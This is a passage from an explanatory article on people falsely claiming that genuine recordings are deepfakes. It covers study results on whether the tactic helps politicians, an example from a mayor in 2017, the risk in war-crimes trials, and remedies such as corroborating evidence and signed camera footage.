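This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of lying. A politician who apologises for being drunk at work also admits it, which could itself lower the rating, and Grohmann and colleagues had no group in which the politician stayed silent. They attribute only about 0.2 of the 1.2 points to a stronger belief that the video was manipulated. For one politician, the average judgement after the deepfake claim was 4.12, where 4 meant "undecided", so the lie made people unsure more than it convinced them.

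It is also unclear how much blaming deepfakes helps a politician beyond an ordinary denial. Schiff and colleagues found that claiming misinformation worked slightly better than a plain denial, but the difference could have been due to chance. Politicians used the tactic before today's AI tools existed. In 2017 an American mayor, Jim Fouts, called recordings of his offensive remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them. Nobody has a complete count of such false claims or of how many succeeded.

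Defendants may benefit in court just from casting doubt on a recording. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a military commander who is shown in a video giving an unlawful order and claims that someone cloned his voice. The claim can help him even if the judges at the International Criminal Court eventually reject it, for instance because prosecutors have to spend time proving that the recording is genuine. The paper describes this risk but doesn't measure how often defendants make such claims.

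The best answer to such a claim is evidence that doesn't depend on one file, such as a second camera, a witness or a record of who has held the recording since it was made. Software that detects AI-made media can help, but it sometimes flags genuine media and misses fakes, and an attacker can alter a file to fool it. Some cameras attach a cryptographic signature that reveals later changes. But a missing signature doesn't show that a recording is fake, because most genuine recordings never had one, including nearly all bystanders' phone footage.
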